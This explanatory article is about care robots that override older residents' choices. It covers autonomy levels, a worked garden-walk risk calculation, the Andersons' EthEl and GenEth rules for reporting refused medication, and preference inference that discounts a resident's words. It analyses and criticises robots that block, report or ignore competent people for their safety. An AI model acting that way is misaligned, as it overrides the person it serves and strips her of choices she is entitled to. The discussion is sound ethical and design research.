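# When Care Robots Override Older People: Robot Decisions and Human Preferences in Eldercare

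## Care robots and the choices they make for older people

Care robots help older people, monitor them or keep them company, at home or in care homes. Some are tabletop devices that talk, others roll through the house and fetch things, and a few large two-armed machines can lift a person out of bed. Much of the interest in them comes from a shortage of care workers. In Japan, people over 65 reached a record 29.6 percent of the population in 2026, and some estimates put the shortage at about 590,000 care workers by 2040, according to *Care Robot Lifts an "Old Person" into a Wheelchair Unaided for the First Time*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng.

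Care robots also make choices, in the limited sense that their software selects an action without anyone approving it first. It determines when to remind the resident (the older person who lives with the robot, in a private home or a care home) about a pill, when to warn her, when to withhold help and when to call someone. Sometimes the robot overrides the resident, meaning that it acts, or refuses to act, against what she has asked for or chosen, often in the name of safety. Human carers override older people too, but a robot follows a rule that somebody set in advance, perhaps without ever meeting the resident, and it does so when nobody else is in the room.

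### What the robots do today

Robbie, a wheeled robot in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, is a fair example of what care robots do each day. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Robbie spends much of the day at a charging station and rolls out several times to ask Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise, or to nudge him to eat lunch or drink water. It combines its own cameras with sensors in the home, so that prompts to wash start only after he has entered the bathroom. The model, Hello Robot's Stretch 4, normally comes with a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it out for someone to drink through a straw.

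Marquis has dementia and a brain injury but is only 59. The University of New Hampshire (UNH) laboratory behind the project built its system for people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. Sanborn (2025) reported in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* that the project had moved from the laboratory into homes by November 2025, with a $2.8 million grant from the US National Institute on Aging. The following September, UNH (2026) announced that participants and caregivers had given positive feedback on a series of home tests, but gave no numbers.

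Care homes are trying robots as well. On 1 July 2026, a robot with the staff number 0755 began work at Shenzhen's social welfare centre. Its duties are to include daily rounds, deliveries and keeping residents company by voice. *Employee No. 0755* (Lin, 2026) reported two days later that the centre was still adapting the robot to the building. In October, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting older adults for a study of ElliQ, a tabletop companion that gives reminders and wellness check-ins.

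Robots are less advanced at lifting people than at other care tasks. Demand is clear, since Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day. In November 2026, ifeng described a laboratory demonstration in which AIREC, a robot from Waseda University and its partners, moved a 15-kilogram dummy with loosely fixed wrists and knees from bed to wheelchair without human help. AIREC's shoulders are too weak to lift a person above roughly 50 kilograms. The lift was also open-loop, meaning that the robot followed a path learned in simulation and did not correct it on the way, so it would not have responded if a resident had changed her mind halfway up. A stronger prototype picked up a grown man at a Beijing retirement community in August, and its maker gives its limit as 90 kilograms, according to *Humanoid Robots Show "Martial Arts", Nursing Robots Show "Special Skills"* (Beijing Daily, 2026).

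### How far they decide for themselves

Robot autonomy is the degree to which a robot selects and carries out actions without human instruction. Even a modest degree can take a lot of human labour. In *Placing a Robot*, Ramirez-Nethersole, Vallès-Peris and Domènech (2026) followed a mobile robot called Temi through its first seven weeks with thirty women in a nursing home near Barcelona in 2023. A caregiver had to program dialogue remotely, deal with glitches and rephrase the residents' questions. One morning she switched the robot on and left it alone. Within minutes a colleague called her back to turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around the room and did not respond to commands. Temi ended up switched off at the back of the room most of the time. Nobody had designed the robot to override people in this way, and some of the overrides residents meet today are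 probably also malfunctions rather than decisions about their safety.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed how care robots talk much more than how they move. Temi worked from scripts and sometimes answered small talk as if a resident had asked for medical help. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) reviewed newer systems in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* and found that developers mostly add a language model to an existing robot as a conversational layer, leaving the movement controls largely unchanged. The robot can then hold a long, open-ended conversation, but it still cannot continuously watch the room, infer the person's state and carry out new physical behaviour in real time.

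However, conversation alone can shift some decisions to the device. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026), by researchers who are installing a voice assistant called Robin in assisted-living apartments, describes a broader move from devices that wait for a command to devices that take the initiative. A device that starts conversations has more occasions to go against a person's wishes than one that waits, because it has to choose when to speak and what to talk about, and it can choose badly. In one study that Qiu and colleagues discuss, a system running on GPT-3.5, now an old model, frequently interrupted Swedish older adults and gave them outdated information. Few of the studies in their review systematically report such failures or explain how a caregiver should step in when the system is uncertain.

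### A ladder of robot autonomy

Researchers often sort these systems by who does which part of a task. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews several such schemes, including one in which the AI's roles range from helping a user who stays in charge to doing part of the work alone. For overrides, it is more useful to sort systems by what happens when the resident disagrees or says nothing, which gives a scale of five levels.

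The examples for the two lowest rungs below come from the Durham apartment. The other three come from *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012), an early survey of the ethics of robot care. Two of these three, the cooker and the night-time alert, were features of a smart home with no robot, which Orpwood and colleagues had fitted out for one man with dementia.

| Rung | What happens | Care example |
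|---|---|---|
| Suggests | The robot speaks or signals and leaves it there | It nudges a man to drink water |
| Acts after consent | The robot asks, and does nothing without a yes | It asks whether he wants to exercise, and starts the video when he agrees |
| Acts unless stopped | The robot goes ahead, but the resident can cancel | The system turns off a cooker left on, and the resident can overrule it |
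| Acts regardless | The robot goes ahead whatever the resident wants | The system alerts staff when he ignores a recorded voice and leaves his apartment at night |
| Refuses | The robot withholds something the resident has asked for | It does not obey an order to throw her off the balcony |

A care robot that asks before acting can seem nearly the same as one that acts unless stopped, as long as the resident responds. If she is silent because she is dozing, did not hear, or needs half a minute to find the word, the first robot does nothing and the second goes ahead. Designers of robots for people with dementia have to expect such silences often.

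Refusal belongs at the top of the scale, even though the robot does less there than at any other level, because a resident who cannot reach the cupboard goes without biscuits whether the robot refuses to fetch them or blocks her way. Whether a robot should withhold biscuits from a resident with diabetes is a harder question than the one Sharkey and Sharkey posed about the balcony, which is easy to answer.

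A robot can have different levels of control for different tasks, and its makers may not make clear which level applies to each. UNH writes that its robot "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts. The announcement doesn't explain how, so this might mean repeating a reminder, telling a spouse or something firmer.

The limited evidence on what older people prefer suggests that they favor lower levels of robot autonomy. In a drawing study that Qiu and colleagues cite, older adults preferred evaluating and approving the robot's suggestions to handing over the decisions. Drawing is low-stakes, though, so this preference may not carry over to decisions about medicines or falls. An cites work in which some older people welcomed exercise reminders but insisted on being able to switch them off. Preferences also differ from person to person. One participant in *Stakeholder Insights for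 Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), an interview study about robots for people with dementia, thought the robot should know "if the person likes being told or asked".

### Deciding and carrying out

Personal autonomy is a person's ability and right to make decisions about their own life, while independence is the ability to do things without help. People often confuse the two, but an older person can have one without the other. *Living with Uncertainty*, a study of older people's decisions, distinguishes self-determination, which is deciding in accordance with one's own will, from independence, which is carrying the decision out. Bart Collopy, a writer on long-term care, similarly distinguished decisional from executional capacity. A contributor to Health Care Ethics USA writes that frail patients who can make decisions but cannot carry them out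 are among the greatest challenges health care providers face.

A woman who can no longer dress herself can still choose her clothes. Her loss of independence is no reason to take that choice from her, but it makes the choice easy to take, because whoever dresses her can save time by picking the clothes. The review *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* found that residents' sense of autonomy centred on daily activities, and much less on rare, large decisions such as end-of-life treatment. Robots like Robbie prompt people about daily activities too, including meals, washing and exercise. *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* defines personal autonomy to include the freedom to decline or withdraw.

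Paternalism is acting against a person's wishes for that person's own good, so whether an override is paternalistic depends partly on its motive. A designer who makes a robot block a doorway to keep a resident from falling is treating her paternalistically. If the robot blocks the doorway because its map is wrong, it still overrides her, but nobody is acting for her own good.

Whether paternalism can be justified usually depends on decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Capacity is specific to each decision, and the law has its own tests for it. A woman who can no longer manage her bank account may still be able to decide whether to go outside.

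### How the concern developed

Sharkey and Sharkey raised six worries about robot care. Older people might have less human contact. They might feel handled like objects and lose control over their lives. They might lose privacy, and personal liberty if robots came to restrain them. Robots sold as companions might deceive and infantilise them. The sixth worry is how far a robot should follow the wishes of an older person in charge of it, and whether that should depend on the person's state of mind.

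Several of these concerns relate to whom the robot is meant to help. Sharkey and Sharkey observed that designers often aim to make life easier for carers. A machine that lifts and feeds people for a carer could then leave an older person with even less sense of control than dependence on a nurse does. Their evidence was uneven, as one would expect at such an early stage. They could draw on studies of loneliness, stress and dementia to support the value of human contact, but they relied mostly on scenarios when discussing loss of control and liberty. They described their goal as identifying probable risks. They objected only to some of the ways people might use robots in eldercare, not to the robots themselves.

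In *Autonomy and Dignity for Elderly Using Socially Assistive Technologies*, Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues (2023) warn of a growing risk that robots' decisions will clash with human values and preferences as robots gain autonomy, and that "overly restrictive decision-making algorithms" can curtail residents' choices. The danger is plausible, but the paper gives no example of it. For the claim about algorithms, they cite only a 2012 review of the effects and effectiveness of socially assistive robots. They mention residents who disclose sensitive information and residents who come to depend on the device for reminders and company, but in neither case does an algorithm restrict anyone.

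However, a robot can also give a resident more control than she had before, as both sets of authors accept. Sharkey and Sharkey retell the case of a man in hospital who spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. When his wife complained, the nurse told her not to worry, because they would have changed the sheets. A robot wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he told it to could have spared him that. To be fair, we have to compare robots with care as it is, including care like this.

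Some robots, like wheelchairs, are steered by the people who use them. The University of Illinois has described how Henry Evans learned to operate a Stretch robot in his own home with small head movements, which a device turns into cursor movements on a laptop. Robbie, a later model in the same line, is used in nearly the opposite way. It runs through a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall, and Marquis responds to it. So the hardware does not determine who is in control. Marquis is content with this arrangement. He told O'Brien that he could not remember to wash his face, and that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". One user in a news story is weak evidence, but his remark makes sense, because a prompt can help a man do what he himself wants to do.

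Relatives and care workers may want different things from a care robot than the older person does. In *Integrated Home Service Robots for Ageing in Place*, Chen and Chou (2026) analysed six interviews from Taiwan, chosen from thirty for their contrasts. The care workers wanted early detection of risks, and the relatives wanted reassurance while they were out. For one of the two older participants, the point was "to make your life more at your own will". Six hand-picked interviews cannot establish how common these views are, but they illustrate how an alert that satisfies a relative could irritate the older person.

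### The walk to the garden

In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old woman in a care home is unsteady on her feet and wants to walk to the garden alone. The care robot by the door can let her go, offer her an arm, warn her, block the way or call staff. Current machines can easily talk and call staff. Giving a steady arm to someone who may fall is much harder, but in this example the robot can do it.

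Nothing here suggests that she is confused. She has decided to go to the garden alone, and her difficulty is in getting there. If the robot warns her, the decision remains hers. Offering its arm seems kindest, since it makes up for the weakness in her legs, but it would not give her the walk alone that she wanted. If the robot blocks her way for her safety, it replaces her decision with somebody else's. If it calls staff without asking her, it is at the "acts regardless" level of the ladder, and whether she gets to the garden then depends on who comes.

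Letting the woman go can also be a considered act of care. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* reports that caregivers often chose not to correct a person with dementia who had become disoriented, and describes this as a deliberate strategy. A robot that doesn't intervene will get less credit than a caregiver would. Her family will want to know why it did nothing if she falls, but probably no one will ask why she spends every afternoon in her chair. A manufacturer that fears blame therefore has a reason to prefer that she stay seated.

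## Decision rules that weigh safety against a resident's choice

The robot by the garden door needs a rule for choosing among its possible actions. A typical rule has five steps. The robot senses the situation, estimates the risk, scores each available action, removes any that a fixed limit forbids, and carries out the highest-scoring action left. A designer can fail to account for the resident's choice at any of these steps.

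### The garden walk as a calculation

The robot's camera records the woman's gait and the wet paving outside, and its software uses these to estimate the probability, p, that she will fall if she walks to the garden alone. The robot also has to infer that she wants to go, and either estimate can be wrong.

To score the actions, somebody has to put the fall and the walk on one scale. Let a fall cost 100 and let the walk be worth 1. Let w be the weight on not thwarting her, so that blocking the door costs w. Letting her go then scores 1 − 100p, and blocking her scores −w. The robot blocks when the second score is higher, which is when

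100p > 1 + w.

With w = 0, her choice itself has no weight, and the robot blocks her whenever the risk of a fall is above 1 in 100. If the true risk is 0.005, the expected harm from a fall is 0.5, which is less than the walk is worth, so a robot with accurate sensors lets her go. If the sensors report 0.02 instead, the expected harm is 2 and the robot blocks her. The measurement error makes it override a choice that its own rule would have allowed.

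With w = 1.5, the robot blocks her only when 100p exceeds 2.5, so she gets to the garden even on the mistaken report. The robot would also let her go if the report of 0.02 were accurate, even though the expected harm from a fall would then outweigh the value of the walk. This is because w gives weight to her choice rather than correcting for bad sensors, which means accepting some risks that the other numbers would rule out because she wants to take them. At a risk of 0.03, however, the same robot blocks her. A designer who thinks the decision is entirely hers would need to set w at 99, so that the robot would not block her even if a fall were certain.

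Only the ratios between these numbers matter. If a manufacturer worried about lawsuits doubles the cost of a fall to 200, the robot with w = 1.5 blocks at any risk above 0.0125, so it stops her again at the reported risk of 0.02, even though w is unchanged. Knowing that a robot's software includes a term for personal autonomy is therefore not very informative without knowing the other terms.

The formula is also biased against the walk because it ignores the risk that she falls in the corridor instead. If q is her risk of falling when the robot blocks her, the robot should block only when 100(p − q) exceeds 1 + w. For a woman who paces the corridor with a risk of 0.015, even a true garden risk of 0.02 would not justify blocking her at w = 0, because the block removes only 0.005 of risk. A robot posted at a door will probably estimate p much more accurately than q.

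Giving the robot more options can also help her. Suppose the robot's arm would cut the risk from 0.02 to 0.002, but being accompanied would reduce the worth of the walk to 0.4. With w = 0, walking on the robot's arm scores 0.2, blocking her scores 0 and letting her go alone scores −1. A robot that can only open or block the door would therefore stop her, but one that can also steady her would offer its arm instead. If she refuses the arm, the robot is left with the original two options.

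### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

A hard constraint is a limit the robot may not cross, however much the resident would gain if it did. Suppose the designer gives the garden robot a hard constraint that p may never exceed 0.01. The robot now rules out "let her go" before it compares any scores.

For a walk worth 1 and w = 0, this changes nothing, because the calculation already blocks her above 0.01. It makes a difference when the walk matters more to her, for example if it is worth 10 because her sister has come from abroad and is sitting in the garden.

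| Rule | Highest risk at which she may go | Robot reads 0.005 | Robot reads 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk worth 1, w = 0 | 0.01 | She goes | Robot blocks |
| Walk worth 1, w = 1.5 | 0.025 | She goes | She goes |
| Walk worth 10, w = 0 | 0.10 | She goes | She goes |
| Walk worth 10, w = 0, hard constraint at 0.01 | 0.01 | She goes | Robot blocks |

Raising w would not help her in the last row either.

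Hard constraints have the advantage that an inspector can check them and nobody can argue them away with an optimistic estimate of the benefit. *Building a Companion* (2026) describes one in an existing product, the tabletop companion ElliQ, which can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user is unwell but cannot access or manage financial data, even when the user asks. That constraint requires no estimate. A limit on the probability of a fall is much less dependable because the robot must first measure the probability, and a sensor that reads 0.02 when the true probability is 0.005 triggers the limit just as a true 0.02 would.

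"Do no harm" is a natural candidate for a hard constraint in care. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, treat it as a minimum requirement for robots in health care, though they expect designers to struggle with it because a robot has to detect harms before it can avoid them, and somebody has to decide which harms it is responsible for avoiding. Their version puts more weight on not causing harm than on preventing it, and in some cases it allows a robot to let harm happen. They contrast this with the first of science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

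At the garden door, Asimov's law requires the robot to stop her if she is likely to fall. The narrower principle lets the robot stand aside, since it would not be causing her fall, but forbids it to grab her arm hard enough to bruise her. On the reading that Hutler and colleagues prefer, "do no harm" is therefore mainly a restriction on how the robot treats her, although it can sound like a reason for blocking her.

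They also argue that people should not use a robot to escape their own obligations. A nurse may hand a task to a robot only if she can reasonably believe that it will not violate her own duties. If they are right, a nurse who may not confine a competent woman indoors may not use a robot to do it either.

### EthEl and its duties

The best-known attempt to build such a rule for eldercare comes from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. They imagined a robot called EthEl, short for ethical eldercare robot, and programmed a small part of it into Nao, a humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring medicine, talk and email an overseer. In *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article in Scientific American, the Andersons call Nao the first robot, to their knowledge, to use an ethical principle to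 choose its actions.

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, one that binds unless another duty outweighs it. In the medication task the robot has three such duties: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect personal autonomy. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Ross gave no general rule for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons, as they explain in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, took inspiration from John Rawls's method of generalising from intuitions about particular cases and then testing the result on further cases.

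A program called GenEth generalises from individual dilemmas. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, scores both and names the better one, supposedly in line with a consensus of ethicists. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's, then looks for a rule that fits every right answer and no wrong ones.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) works through an example about a car that can take control from its driver, a conflict much like the one at the garden door. In the first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the car should leave him alone. The program starts with a rule under which every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises the rule's minimum scores until taking control no longer qualifies. The resulting rule allows an action to be worse for the driver's autonomy by at most one degree. In the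 second case, the driver drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist decides that the car should take over. Taking over is two degrees worse for his autonomy, which the first rule does not allow, so the program adds a second clause under which an action is also preferable if it is at least one degree better at staying in lane. This clause sets no limit on the loss of autonomy because neither case required one.

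If the ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then withdraw a verdict, add a duty that separates the cases or use a finer scale. This is a strength of the method, because people who disagree about a case can at least find out whether they disagree about the facts, the degrees or the priority of the duties.

### When the robot reports a refusal

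The rule that GenEth produced for refused medication appears in full in Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. Harm and personal autonomy run from −1 to +1, and benefit from −2 to +2. For each duty, the robot subtracts the score for not notifying the overseer from the score for notifying. A positive difference on harm means that notifying prevents more of it. The robot should notify if at least one of these clauses holds:

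- the difference on harm is at least 1;
- the difference on benefit is at least 3;
- the difference on harm is at least −1, on benefit at least −3 and on personal autonomy at least −1.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the rule with a patient who refuses a medicine that he needs to avoid harm. Notifying scores +1 on avoiding harm and −1 on personal autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. The differences are 2 and −2, so the first clause holds and the robot reports him.

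Now suppose that the medicine would only make him slightly more comfortable. Harm is 0 either way. Notifying scores +1 on benefit and −1 on personal autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse, so the differences are 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for personal autonomy. The first clause fails. The second fails because it requires a benefit difference of at least 3. The third fails because notifying would reduce his personal autonomy by two degrees and the clause permits only one. The robot therefore does not notify anyone.

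The first clause has no term for personal autonomy. If staying silent would cause at least one degree of harm and reporting would prevent it, the robot reports the patient, however firmly he objects. The clause works much like a hard constraint, even though the rule appears to weigh duties against each other. We can infer from how GenEth learns that the term is missing because no training case had a patient's refusal prevail over a difference of one degree or more in harm. A single such case would have forced the program to write a different clause.

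The clauses can conflict when the difference is exactly one. If the actions tie on benefit and there is a loss of two degrees on personal autonomy, the first clause favours notifying, but the third favours not notifying when the comparison is reversed. A robot that checks both directions would find neither action preferable. The published case avoids this conflict because its difference is two.

It matters a great deal whether a missed pill counts as lost benefit or as harm. In the Andersons' scenario of EthEl's working day, the robot reminds a resident to take a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, and EthEl accepts this. He ignores the second reminder. A doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so the duty to prevent harm now applies. EthEl explains this to him and, when he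 still doesn't agree, tells a nurse. The pill and his wish to be left in peace haven't changed, but his discomfort now counts as harm. This isn't unreasonable, since much pain is worse than a little discomfort, but whoever draws the line between lost benefit and harm also decides when the robot stops accepting his refusal.

In the Nao prototype, the overseer, typically a physician, enters the information that determines when the robot tells a nurse that a patient has refused his medicine. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, list these inputs: when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that could follow if he doesn't (none, some or considerable), how many hours that harm would take to develop, and the equivalent figures for the benefit of taking it. The robot adjusts its scores for harm and benefit as the hours pass.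 The patient enters nothing, although the Andersons assume that he is a competent adult. Telling a nurse escalates the matter against his wishes, though it is a much milder override than forcing him to take the pill, and the nurse may well accept his refusal.

The rule also omits probability. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge this and argue that probability and time belong in the part of the system that works out the scores, not in the principle itself. But this puts the hardest question in a part of the system that the ethicists' consensus doesn't cover. If someone applied the same clause to the garden walk, they would have to convert a 0.5 percent chance of a broken hip into a whole number. The rule would leave room for her choice if they rounded the risk down to 0, but not if they rounded it up to one degree of harm.

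### From reporting to warning

Later versions of the robot have more duties and more actions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the whole process. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "reminded" and "refused medication". A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, uses these to score each of six actions on each of seven duties. The robot then ranks the actions using a learned principle of ten clauses and carries out the highest-ranked one.

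The table below gives their scores for the moment after a patient has refused his medicine. It omits two duties on which every action scores 0. "Seek task" means going back to look for other work, which amounts to leaving him alone. "Warn" means telling him the robot will notify an overseer if he keeps refusing.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect personal autonomy |
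|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The rows follow the principle's ranking, so the robot warns him. Warning and notifying differ only in the last column, where notifying is the worse violation. This improves on the three-clause rule, which could only choose between reporting a patient and not reporting him. Slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* give the same two scores, −1 and −2, for a situation in which the robot's best action is simply to remind.

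Personal autonomy decides between warning and notifying, but it has no influence on whether the robot leaves the patient alone ("seek task"). Notifying ranks above leaving him alone under a clause that requires it to prevent at least one more degree of harm. The clause also limits how much good the robot may give up to two degrees, but for personal autonomy the limit is −4, the largest loss the scale allows, so it has no effect. Leaving him alone scores only 0 for respecting his refusal, and notifying would still rank higher if that score were +2. If he ignores the warning, the robot next notifies the overseer.

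A yes-or-no perception also leaves out why he refused. The robot would register "refused medication" whether he felt sick or had decided against the drug after months of thought. Liao and colleagues add a check for perceptions that contradict each other, such as a battery that seems both low and fully charged, but it would miss a misheard "no" because that doesn't conflict with any other perception.

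### How ethicists tested the principles

The Andersons tested four of GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, the reconsideration of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 percent) matched GenEth's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth's answer on every question.

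These figures favor the program, because about 60 percent of the questions came from the cases on which the Andersons had trained it, and one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who gave the same answer as the program on all 28. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 answers out of 112, or about 85 percent. That is still high, and decent evidence that the principles match what some ethicists think about short written dilemmas. But the test provides almost no evidence about what residents think, since none of them took it, or about how well the robot assigns the scores in a real room.

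The ethicists disagreed most about treatment reconsideration, or whether a health care worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the decision as final. Anderson and Anderson respond that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and they point to the clearer agreement about medication reminders. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That rule is sensible, but it could exclude more than they seem to expect, because a robot that warns a patient after he has refused his medicine is also trying again to change his mind.

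Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report running the approach on a simulated and a real eldercare robot. They repeat the claim that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This may be true of pushing and lying, but the treatment questions give some reason to doubt that it extends to refusals.

### Who sets the numbers

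The main argument for rules like these is that people can read them. Anyone can see that the first of the three clauses has no term for personal autonomy, and the Andersons can trace each clause to the cases that produced it. A neural network trained on thousands of nurses' decisions might have the same gap, but it would be much harder to find.

Explaining a particular action to the person in front of the robot is harder. Liao and colleagues, who include the Andersons, concede that the existing robot could not explain its choices because much of what it relied on was implicit. They propose turning each comparison into a formal argument that can defeat others. The robot could then tell a patient that it warned him because a warning intrudes on him less than a report does. If he asked why it didn't just go away, it could answer that warning him prevents more harm, and he would at least know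 which reasons to object to.

Anderson and Anderson also have a good reason for ranking actions instead of only forbidding some. They point out that designers who rely on ad hoc prohibitions often restrict a robot more than necessary, and that a robot that only avoids wrongdoing has no reason to do helpful things, such as fetching someone a book.

Misselhorn (2019) makes the most direct criticism, in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*. Misselhorn, a philosopher, doubts that ethicists are experts in the way cardiologists are, because they disagree so much, and argues that the people a decision affects should say which values matter in it. Misselhorn also finds the Andersons' list of duties too short. It lumps physical health together with mental well-being and leaves out dignity, bodily integrity and privacy. Misselhorn's final objection is that the learned rules are rigid,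 so they treat a resident who fears falling above all else the same as one who hates fuss.

The complaint about missing values seems to me the easiest to fix, 

since GenEth can add a duty whenever a case calls for one. Reporting a refusal to a nurse discloses something private, for example, and an ethicist who noticed this could add a column for privacy. The rigidity goes deeper, because everyone in the building gets the rule that the ethicists' cases produced. Yet nothing in the algorithm requires the cases to come from ethicists. It would accept a resident's own verdicts just as readily, although she would have to supply a fair number of them.

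Misselhorn proposes a similar approach, in which designers would first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care. Each resident would then choose between options in a series of scenarios, and the robot would build a profile of how she ranks those values and adjust it as she comments on its decisions. In the garden example, the woman would in effect set w herself. Some older people may ask for too little because they feel useless or undeserving. Misselhorn would address this by discussing the values with them in interviews and focus groups instead of letting experts decide for them. That might help at the design stage, but it would not identify a resident who later sets her own w low to avoid being a nuisance.

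Other ways of scoring actions have the same difficulty. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means securing enough of it but not necessarily the most. Nobody would then have to rank duties, but somebody would still have to determine how much of the woman's welfare lies in walking to the garden alone, which is much the same question as how large w should be. The model described in Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* weighs the agent's character, the deed and its consequences, and somebody must set those weights too.

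Misselhorn's proposal was only a plan in 2019. It is only for people living at home who are frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. That would exclude many people with dementia, the group for whom the New Hampshire laboratory built Robbie's system.

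## How robots infer what a resident wants

The calculation at the garden door was based on the assumption that the woman wants to go out. A robot cannot observe this directly, so it has to estimate her wishes from her words, the direction she is walking in, her habits and perhaps a line in her care record. Engineers call this preference inference. It can help her, for example when a robot works out that she wants her coat and fetches it before she has found the word. But unlike a purely obedient machine, a robot that infers preferences can also override her by refusing a request because it has calculated that she doesn't really want what she is asking for.

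### Choices as evidence

Most methods start from a simple model of how people choose. Each of a person's options has some value to her, and she usually picks a good one but sometimes slips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that she picks a particular option as

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all her options.

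The number β (beta) measures how closely a resident's choices follow her own preferences. At β = 0 she picks at random, so the robot can learn nothing about what she wants from her choices. When β is high, she almost always picks the option she values most. Given two options whose values to her differ by 1, she picks the better one 90 percent of the time at β = 2.2 and 60 percent of the time at β = 0.4. Engineers usually call β her "rationality". The name is unfortunate in care, because a stroke that impairs her speech lowers β just as poor judgement does.

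The robot then uses this model to infer what she wants from what she chooses. It starts with a probability for each thing she might want, called the prior. After she chooses, it raises the probability of the wishes that would have made her choice likely.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to more than spoken requests. If a resident pushes the robot's arm aside, the robot can infer that she prefers the arm's new path to the old one. If she switches the robot off, it can infer that she would rather have it stop than finish its task. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of a preference, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

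These inferences depend on the robot knowing which options the resident had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong list of options can lead to wrong inferences. Such mistakes are easy to make in a care home. A woman who cannot reach the off switch has not chosen to leave the robot running, and the shoes by her door may reflect only the night staff's preferences, not hers.

### "Let me pass"

Suppose the robot gives a 0.3 chance that the woman really wants to walk to the garden. "Really" refers to her settled preference, which is what she wants on reflection and over time, and which may differ from what she says at one moment. She says "let me pass". If her words match her wishes 90 percent of the time, the chance that she wants to go becomes

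(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 0.79.

If the robot obeys whenever this chance is above one half, it moves aside. At 60 percent, the same words raise the chance to only 0.18 ÷ 0.46 = 0.39, so the robot overrides her. A more realistic robot would also consider how harmful a fall would be.

| How often her words match her wishes | Chance she wants to go, starting from 0.3 | Chance she wants to go, starting from 0.5 |
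|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If a nurse marks the woman as confused and the software converts that into a value of 60 percent, the same request that opened the door yesterday will no longer open it, even if nothing about her has changed.

If the resident repeats her request and the robot counts each one as fresh evidence, then at 60 percent the chance rises to 0.49 after the second request and 0.59 after the third, so she gets out by insisting. However, a designer might well treat repetition as a symptom of dementia and count her three requests as one, in which case repeating herself would not change the estimate.

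The best setting for β is partly an empirical question. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied it in simulations and with human volunteers in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Overrating people's reliability, by setting β too high, did much more damage than underrating it, because the robot then treated their mistakes as strong evidence of what they wanted. The researchers advise designers without a good estimate to err on the low side.

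That advice suits a robot that starts from even odds. The right-hand column of the table shows that even 60 percent reliability is enough for the robot to obey when its prior is 0.5, but not when it is 0.3. Ghosal and colleagues do not discuss care, but when β is low and the prior is already against the resident, her words have very little effect.

The paper also describes a better way to estimate β: give a person a known goal and measure how well her feedback fits it. Its experiments used four such goals, with five pieces of feedback each. A care robot could do something similar by asking a resident to point to the red cup. Unlike a diagnosis from two years ago, this would at least measure how well she is communicating that morning.

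### Games in which only the person knows the goal

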